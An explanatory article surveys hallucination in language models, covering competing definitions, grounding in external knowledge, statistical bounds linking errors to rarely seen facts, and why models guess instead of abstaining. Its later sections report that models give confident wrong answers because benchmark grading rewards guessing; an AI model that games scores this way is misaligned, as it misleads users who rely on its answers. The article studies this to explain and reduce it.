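# Hallucination in Language Models and the Case for Grounding Generation in External Knowledge

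## What hallucination, grounding and seed knowledge mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Most of what they produce is fluent and much of it is correct, but some of it is false or unsupported by the documents it should be reporting. Researchers call this hallucination. A common remedy is to give the model relevant facts before it writes, so that its text can be based on information a reader could look up. The case for this remedy depends on how language models produce text and on what counts as a hallucination, which researchers still dispute.

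### How a language model writes

The program first breaks text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it picks a special token that marks the end. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls such models autoregressive, which means that each prediction takes the earlier output as input.

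Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.85 and "Sydney" 0.08, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (these figures are invented for illustration). If the program always takes the most probable token, it will write "Canberra" every time. Many systems instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which makes the text less repetitive, but "Sydney" will then come up about once in twelve attempts. When it does, the model predicts the next token from text that includes "Sydney", so a sentence about the parliament buildings in Sydney may well follow.

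The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step, where the bar means "given":

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, think it is misleading to blame this word-by-word procedure for false output, because any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a chain of this sort, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. The training objective, which determines what the probabilities measure, matters more. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls it the most basic reason for hallucination, since the model learns to produce a plausible continuation of a text, whether or not it is true. The model gives "Canberra" a high probability because such sentences tend to continue that way in the training data, and it does not look anything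 up at any step.

### Parametric and external knowledge

A model's context is all the text it can read while it writes: instructions, the question, any supplied documents and its own output so far. The model also draws on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model practises prediction on a very large body of text, and its weights come to encode many facts. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights alone. External knowledge is information outside the weights, in documents, databases or web pages, and it can affect an answer only through the context. Some information is available almost only from these external sources. Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, mention a company's own terminology and private information that never appeared in the training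 data, and add that further training is usually an inefficient way to add these to the weights.

An observer often cannot tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's weights. If a prompt accurately describes Paris and then asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the correct answer could come from either or both. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) avoids this problem by using counterfactual texts. If the supplied text puts the tower in Rome, the answer "Rome" shows that the model used the text, and any other answer, including "Paris", shows that it did not.

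Parametric knowledge is also hard to assess because a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count a fact as accessible if some rewording of the question, with no added hint, brings out the correct answer. They put each question to the models in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and different ways of picking the next token. They call a wrong answer a semantic illusion if some variant corrects it, and a confabulation if it stays wrong in every variant and the model never expresses doubt. They point out that the second label is provisional, since a 31st paraphrase might bring out the correct answer.

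### From translation to chatbots

"Hallucination" had a fairly positive sense when it was first used in computing. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to computer vision, where it referred to useful techniques such as filling in the missing parts of an image. It came to mean a fault in research on machine translation, where *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations that were "completely untethered from the source material".

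*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) made the test more exact for summarisation by defining a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document does not support. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported passages in five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC news articles, four written by different systems and one by the BBC's own journalists. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. The systems were small by present standards, so the rate is a poor guide to current models, but the definition is still used. Under it, even a correct statement can be a hallucination. For example, one article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London never gave the year of the election. One system's summary and the journalist's summary both added "2016", which was correct but counted as a hallucination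 because it was not supported by the article.

Maynez and colleagues accepted such cases, arguing that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is true. However, over 90% of the material that their annotators identified as coming from outside the documents was wrong.

Two years later, a survey by Ji and colleagues defined hallucination as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they considered the standard definition. They defended the metaphor on the grounds that a psychological hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text likewise looks as though it has a basis.

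Defining hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source fits chatbots poorly, because people who ask them questions usually provide no source. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong, but there was no document for them to be unfaithful to.

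So the meaning of "hallucination" broadened. Zhang and colleagues use the word for output that conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier output, or established knowledge. Everyday usage broadened too, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes the phrase "a plausible but false or misleading response" from a dictionary entry of that year. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give what may be the broadest definition, false information that a language model outputs, in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai.

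Researchers still do not agree on how to define hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, which distinguishes it from a hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps". They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should make this distinction, and four said their own work had done so. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that differences in scores across tests partly reflect differences in how the tests define hallucination.

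### Two kinds of error

Much of the literature divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but the meanings of these terms can differ between papers. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For instance, one summary described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor, when the article had named him as a likely rival candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document does not contain.

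*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, keeps the same two terms but defines them differently. Intrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the input, and the category now includes statements that the input merely fails to support. Extrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues use a third version, in which intrinsic hallucinations contradict the user's prompt and extrinsic ones contradict the training data or external reality. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination comes from asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten separate trials the model answered 2 or 3, although the prompt shows that the answer is 1.

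These schemes classify the correct but unsupported "2016" differently. Maynez and colleagues class it as extrinsic. Under the HalluLens definitions it seems to be intrinsic, because the input does not support it. Under Kalai's definition it is not a hallucination, because it contradicts neither the prompt nor the world. Bang and colleagues also exclude false statements that agree with the training data, so if a model repeats a popular myth that appeared often in its training data, they consider this a factuality problem, not a hallucination.

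Two plainer terms avoid most of this. A factual error is a statement that does not match the world. A faithfulness error is a statement that contradicts the supplied source or goes beyond it, whether or not it is true. This division roughly follows *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), whose faithfulness category also includes ignored instructions and faulty reasoning steps. "Hallucination" can remain the general term for plausible output that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it in much the same way.

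A model can make a faithfulness error without making a factual error, and vice versa. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a context which states that Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers "1998" makes a faithfulness error, though its answer is true, while a model that answers "2001" is faithful to the context but makes a factual error because the context is wrong.

Which answer is better depends on what the user wanted, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to make that dependence explicit in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They argue that anyone who tests for hallucination has to specify a reference world that fixes what counts as true, the part of that world the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. In their example, a model is given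 a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination and a researcher on general question answering might not, and each would be right under their own field's policy. The definition is stricter about contradictions than about additions. It labels a claim that the reference world leaves open "unknown" rather than false, so much of what Maynez and colleagues marked as extrinsic would no longer count as hallucination.

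### Grounding and seed knowledge

"Grounding" has several meanings too. In robotics it means linking an instruction to an action, and in computer vision it means linking a phrase to a region of an image. Here it means what *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) calls epistemic grounding, the relation between language and information in a knowledge base. Epistemic grounding is older than language models. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, searched a store of rules and facts to suggest diagnoses.

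*Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) defines a language model's response as grounded when a reader can attribute every claim in it to a document in a chosen knowledge base, which might be a handful of private files or the entire web. For example, a healthcare company may want its chatbot to state only what appears in articles the company trusts, with citations so that users can check.

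Lee and colleagues ask for more. In their example a personnel department gives a model a candidate's CV and asks about the candidate's qualifications. One response leaves out an important item from the CV, which is unfair to the candidate. Another adds something flattering from the model's parametric knowledge, which is unfair to everybody else. Both are relevant and both fit the CV in a loose way, so older tests would pass them. Lee and colleagues therefore break the context and the response into atomic facts, short sentences that carry one piece of information each ("Napoleon is a French general" yields two), and set two conditions:

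- every fact in the context that the answer needs appears in the response;
- every fact in the response appears in the context.

Neither condition requires an answer to be true. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the capital of Australia. If a model answers "Canberra" from its weights and the supplied evidence does not contain that fact, the answer is correct but ungrounded. A grounded answer can be wrong if the evidence is bad.

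Seed knowledge means facts placed in the context before generation starts, for the model to build on. The CV and the sentence about Google and 2001 are both examples. The phrase is descriptive rather than an established technical term. Lee and colleagues write of "external contexts", and when a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context, the method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A person or a program supplies seed knowledge, while grounding is a property of the generated text, so supplying seed knowledge does not guarantee a grounded answer. If the context says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and the model answers "Paris", the model has received seed knowledge but its answer is ungrounded.

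### The argument for grounding

The case for supplying facts in this way runs in four steps.

1. Models invent content for reasons built into their training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, locate these reasons in next-word prediction and in tests that reward unwarranted guessing.
2. Invented content does harm. Huang and colleagues note that people make decisions on the strength of what these systems tell them, and the risk taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues sorts the resulting harms into kinds.
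3. Relevant facts in the context make invention less likely. The comparison is with the same model working from its weights alone, and the claim allows that some invention will remain.
4. So generation should be grounded in external knowledge.

The first three steps are factual claims that evidence can support or undermine separately. The conclusion is a recommendation, so it also requires that supplying facts be worth the effort compared with other remedies. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, for example, lists retrieval alongside a quite different strategy, training the model to say "I don't know".

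## Why learning from text produces false statements

The case for grounding begins with the claim that training itself leads models to invent content. An informal account from 2021 lists the ways a likely sentence can be untrue. A mathematical account from 2025 gives a lower limit on how often a freshly pretrained model must write something false. The limit depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data.

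### Likely is not the same as true

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, give an informal account of why learning from text produces false statements in their catalogue of risks, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. Their central point is that likelihood is an unreliable sign of truth, and that faulty training data is only part of the reason.

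Training text from the web contains honest mistakes and deliberate disinformation. It also contains many novels, poems and jokes that nobody meant as fact, so a model that has learned its training text well should give some probability to "dragons live behind this mountain range". That is harmless in a bedtime story, but the models of 2021 did not reliably distinguish requests for a story from requests for information.

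A language model can produce false statements even if its training data contains only true ones. Weidinger and colleagues imagine such a model learning from sentences like "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It may still assign a reasonably high probability to "Leila owns a cat", which follows the same pattern but may well be false. Models also recombine familiar phrases to write true sentences that aren't in their training data, so it would be hard to train out this kind of error without losing that ability.

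How often a sentence occurs is also a poor guide to whether it is true. People write "pigs fly" without believing it, and a true sentence can differ from a false one by a single word, as in "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly". Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which ELMo and BERT, two small early models, did not reliably distinguish such pairs. They also describe a bias towards common words in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, which often answered "America" when the right answer was a rarely mentioned place such as Keetmanshoop in Namibia. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formalises this bias. In its framework, a model chooses between two candidates, and the evidence in the prompt favours one of them. If the other candidate occurs more often with the same kind of task in the pretraining data, this frequency acts as a prior that can outweigh the evidence.

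The truth of many sentences also depends on who says them, when, and where. "Obama is president" was true from 2009 to 2017 and has been false since. Training text seldom records the circumstances that made "the sun is shining" or "I like you" true, so a model usually cannot learn them. Weidinger and colleagues say this arguably sets a theoretical limit on models that learn from language alone. Putting today's date or a recent news page in the context can ease the problem, but it does not update the model's weights.

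From all this they concluded that making models larger would not be enough to stop them giving high probabilities to false statements.

### What has happened since 2021

Weidinger and colleagues finished their report in the summer of 2021, over a year before the release of ChatGPT. Kalai and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. It is hard to credit this improvement to size alone, because as models grew, developers also added better post-training, step-by-step reasoning and web search. Larger scale does seem to remove errors that break a regular pattern, and Kalai and colleagues note that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unclosed.

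Leading models often answer hard factual questions wrongly. For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four of them, with default settings, on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly and 28% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 49% correctly and 44% wrongly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% correctly and 30% wrongly, abstaining on the rest.

Larger models do not always do better. The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) cites figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on how often models give a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they do not have the right one. The rate was 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. The two models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides size, so the comparison shows only that a smaller model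 can be better at abstaining.

The newest models now almost never cite works that do not exist, according to Stanford research described in Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian news report *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*. But many invented references had already entered the scientific literature. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that there were at least 146,932 non-existent ones in 2025 alone. Some of the difference is probably because people wrote those papers with older models.

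The forecast has held so far, although Weidinger and colleagues had denied only that scale would solve the problem fully.

### Judging a text and writing one

Weidinger's account explains why false statements should occur, but not how many to expect. Kalai and colleagues get a number by comparing two tasks, writing a valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. They show that a model that is bad at judging must also be bad at writing.

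"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with a finite set of plausible texts and divides it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. It assumes that the training data contains no errors, which makes the result stronger, since errors in real data would only lead to more errors in the model's output. It then defines a classification problem called Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to label each text as valid or as an error. Half of the texts come from the training distribution, so they are all valid, and half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely.

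Any language model can act as a classifier here, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise to label it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_IIV is the share of Is-It-Valid items that it labels wrongly. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

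The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and the proof takes each in turn.

1. It may label an error as valid. Any particular error comes up in the Is-It-Valid problem with probability 1/(2|E|). If the model labels it valid, the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. So errors above the threshold add at least twice as much to err as they add to err_IIV.
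2. It may label a valid text as an error. Valid texts make up half of the items, so twice the rate of these mistakes equals the total probability that the training distribution gives to texts below the threshold. The model's own total for that region can be smaller by at most δ. Little of it can lie on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Everything else below the threshold must lie on errors.

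Adding the two parts gives the bound.

A person's birthday, for example, has 365 possible dates, one right and 364 wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half of the items, so err_IIV is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

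A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors if that phrase counts as valid. The theorem allows for this through δ. If the phrase never occurs in the training data, δ is 1, because the model puts all of its probability on a text to which the training distribution gives none. The bound is then below zero, so it is consistent with any error rate.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model can therefore avoid errors if δ is large, but pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Pretraining usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for text x. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs.

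Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on texts above the threshold, but only 60% of the training text falls there, so δ is 0.1. If we multiply the model's probabilities for those texts by a factor s and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is the model's share minus the data's share, 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Because the slope is positive, making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. A model whose loss is at a minimum cannot be improved this way, so its δ must be zero. The argument assumes only that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

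Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often things happen, and a small δ is a weak form of it. Kalai and colleagues compare it to checking whether a weather forecaster's average predicted chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rained. A forecaster who knows very little can pass that test, and so can a model that gives every text the same probability.

The argument is consistent with OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. The theorem therefore applies mainly to base models, which have only been pretrained. Post-training could in principle remove the remaining errors, but it has not, and Kalai and colleagues think this is largely because grading rewards guesses.

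### Birthdays and the singleton rate

The bound matters most where the Is-It-Valid problem is hard, and the problem is hardest where there is no pattern to learn. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), proved a result for facts of this kind, which it calls arbitrary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) uses two examples to explain how that paper distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. No rule determines that *The Shining* came out in 1977, so a model has to learn the date from text that mentions it. But a model that has learned how decimals work can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that comparison.

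Kalai and Vempala use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many arbitrary facts a model has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once. Turing's method gives about a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught. Many one-off catches suggest that many species are still missing.

Kalai and colleagues extend the 2024 theorem to cover prompts and abstentions. In their version, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of the other questions, and "I don't know" is always a valid response. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. By Turing's estimate, this is roughly the probability that a new example will contain an answer to a question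 that is not answered in the training data.

Training tells the model nothing about those answers, so the proof can treat them as if chance picked them after training had finished. Whatever labels the model gives to the possible answers, its average error rate on this part of the Is-It-Valid problem is then one half. The factor of two in the main bound turns that half back into the whole singleton rate. With probability of at least 99%,

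err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for luck in the sample. For a singleton rate of 20%, the figures are as follows.

| Training examples, N | Allowance for luck | Lower bound on errors, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 33% | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 12% | about 8% |
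| 1 billion | 0.5% | about 19% |

Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible. An algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data can be perfectly calibrated with an error rate of at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√N, which is just under 20% for a billion examples.

The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of a real training set, and the rate varies greatly by subject. Training data mentions the capitals of most countries many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound gives no information about them. Models rarely get these capitals wrong. Typical singletons are a birthday that appears only in one obituary and a decision that appears only in the notes of one town meeting.

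### Tests of the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. When they raised the singleton rate from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This share is below the singleton rate, but it fits the theorem because miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

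They then trained four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer false statements. To test the role of calibration directly, they took a T5 model with a singleton rate of about 28% and repeated 5% of its examples ten times in the last stage of training. This made the model overconfident about those examples, so its calibration got worse, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy when completing prompts stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy would have kept improving slowly, but hallucination would have stayed higher.

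Repeating examples early in training cut the GPT-2 models' hallucinations by only 8 to 10%, and repeating them late made hallucination worse. Current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure may not carry over to them. Kalai and colleagues think the study largely corroborates their theory, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study. The study is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it does not show how much of a large chatbot's hallucination the mechanism explains.

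Two papers from 2026 examine the trade-offs of removing these errors. The 2024 theorem assumed both that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that they have equal expected probability. *Innovation* (2026) drops the second assumption and still proves that any model that makes statements beyond its training data must hallucinate at a comparable rate. If few unseen statements are true and nothing distinguishes them from false ones, most of a model's new statements will be false, however large the training set.

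Uzunoglu and colleagues question the first assumption because it would make scientific discovery by a model practically impossible. Some untested ideas are more promising than others. If each promising idea has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes them should produce one discovery for each hallucination. The team trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and counted exact matches with results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries. A developer who removes singletons to reduce hallucination may therefore also lose some correct new ideas.

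### Rare facts in larger models

Most studies of larger models find that they get rare facts wrong more often. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on factual questions rose with the number of relevant documents in the pretraining data. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested three leading models on who wrote 9,108 academic papers in eight disciplines. The models invented authors less often for papers with more citations. These papers also tended to appear more often in two large pretraining collections, so citation counts are a reasonable stand-in for how often a paper appears in pretraining data.

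The theorem is about answers that training never supplied, but that study also found errors of another kind. When the models failed to recall who wrote a little-cited paper, a multiple-choice version of the question showed that in most cases the information was in their weights, though they could not produce it on request.

Invented references raise a similar problem. A publication usually appears in several places, such as the author's website, a CV and other papers' reference lists, so few publications should be singletons, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest another cause, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) supports this idea with a theorem about storing a set of facts in limited memory. The most memory-efficient solution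 gives some non-facts the same high confidence as facts, and a small network with 15,145 parameters learned to behave in much the same way.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models for the code numbers of medical concepts in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. It found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often a model invented its code. But the study measured frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a condition that is common in hospitals may have a code number that is rare on the web. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the theorem than against the simple rule that models are reliable on common concepts.

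### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no improvement in training or design can eliminate hallucination. They represent the truth as a computable function that gives the correct output for every input, and count any mismatch between a model and this function as a hallucination. Learning theory shows that no model can learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate on some inputs.

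Proofs that hallucination is inevitable usually use a diagonal argument. The argument numbers the models in some family and the possible prompts. It then defines the correct answer to prompt 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to prompt 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model in the family therefore gets at least one prompt wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) points out that another inevitability proof, based on the problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop, has essentially the same structure.

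The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. It establishes that errors exist but not how often users will meet them, so hallucinations can be both inevitable and statistically negligible. The definition of hallucination is also very broad. It covers any mismatch with the correct answer, including "I don't know" except when that is the correct answer.

Kalai and colleagues reject that conclusion, arguing that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator to do things like give the chemical symbol for gold or compute 3 + 8, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. Their own bound does not rule out such a system, because the system's δ is large. They add that a model does not need to be large to abstain well. A small model that has learned no Māori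 can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

The two sides address different questions. Xu and colleagues show that no system can answer every question correctly, while Kalai and colleagues show that a system can avoid false answers by declining to answer some questions. Declining makes a system less useful, and the database with a calculator would make a very poor chatbot. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work with a similar trade-off, in which a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

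The inevitability theorem does not quite justify grounding, although some writers use it that way. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that external aids such as RAG are indispensable because internal methods cannot eliminate hallucination. The theorem also applies to a model combined with a fixed database, because the pair is itself a computable system. Retrieval may well make errors rarer, but that has to be shown by measurement.

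### What external knowledge can and cannot supply

Grounding is best suited to errors that come from missing facts. If a birthday appeared once or never in the training data, a passage that states it gives the model the fact it lacked. A passage can also help with facts that are in the weights but hard to recall, such as who wrote a little-cited paper. *When the Wrong Key Wins* cites earlier research which found that retrieval helped most with rarely mentioned facts, as this explanation would predict.

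Other errors come from weak computation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK even though the question contained the word. Kalai and colleagues class this as a poor-model error. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and counted correctly. An encyclopedia article about DeepSeek would not have helped either model count the letters.

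A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the two before it. It therefore cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so the model must treat them alike, and if they are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time. Adding a paragraph about the woman beforehand would not help. Current models can process very long contexts, but some problems are still infeasible for any computer, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message without the key.

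Many errors in professional use also seem to involve reasoning. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Breazeal, 2025) reports tests of 11 models on medical tasks. Asking the models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86% of the comparisons. Physicians traced 64 to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than gaps in knowledge. Models with special medical training also did worse than general ones, with a median of 51% of responses free of hallucination compared with 77%. Extra medical text in training had evidently not made up for weaker general ability. Training on more text is different from putting a relevant document in the context, but these results suggest that supplying more facts would leave many of these errors in place.

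Some facts are also missing from every source. If nobody has published a person's birthday, neither a larger model nor a better search will find it, and the only reliable answer is "I don't know".

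## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Models often guess when they could answer "I don't know". In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. The correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT's main suggestion was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the three replies was "I don't know" or a request for more context.

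Pretraining makes a base model likely to guess when it does not know the answer. This habit seems to survive post-training, which turns the base model into a chatbot, partly because guessing raises the scores developers aim for. Fine-tuning a model on facts it did not already have can make the problem worse, and the internal mechanism that should stop a model from answering when it does not know sometimes fails.

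### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" always scores zero, while a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the highest expected score under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. The grader accepts at least one of a finite list of possible answers, so at least one of them has some chance of earning the point, while an abstention always scores zero.

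Their alternative charges for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model does best by answering when its confidence is above t and abstaining when it is below. For a model that is 60% confident, the figures are as follows.

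| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

At a threshold t of 0.75, for example, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right can expect to gain 0.6 × 1 and lose 0.4 × 3. (Kalai and colleagues misprinted this penalty as 2 in the first version of their paper.) An equivalent scheme removes the penalty and gives t points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

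Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and doing so in the benchmarks on which developers already compete rather than in separate tests of hallucination. The right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the maximum load of a lift usually matters more than inventing the meaning of an acronym. If the question states no penalty, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses can each rank first, depending on how the grader scores wrong answers.

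### What the main benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appeared on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to rate chat replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions seem to put "I don't know" at 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 given to a fair reply with factual errors. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but Google and OpenAI both reported results on several of them when they released models.

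Such grading affects how models rank. Kalai and colleagues gave two small OpenAI models the SimpleQA questions, first in their ordinary form and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
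| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. It attempts a further 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rises by only 5.8 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers are right. GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, and this lowered its rank under ordinary grading.

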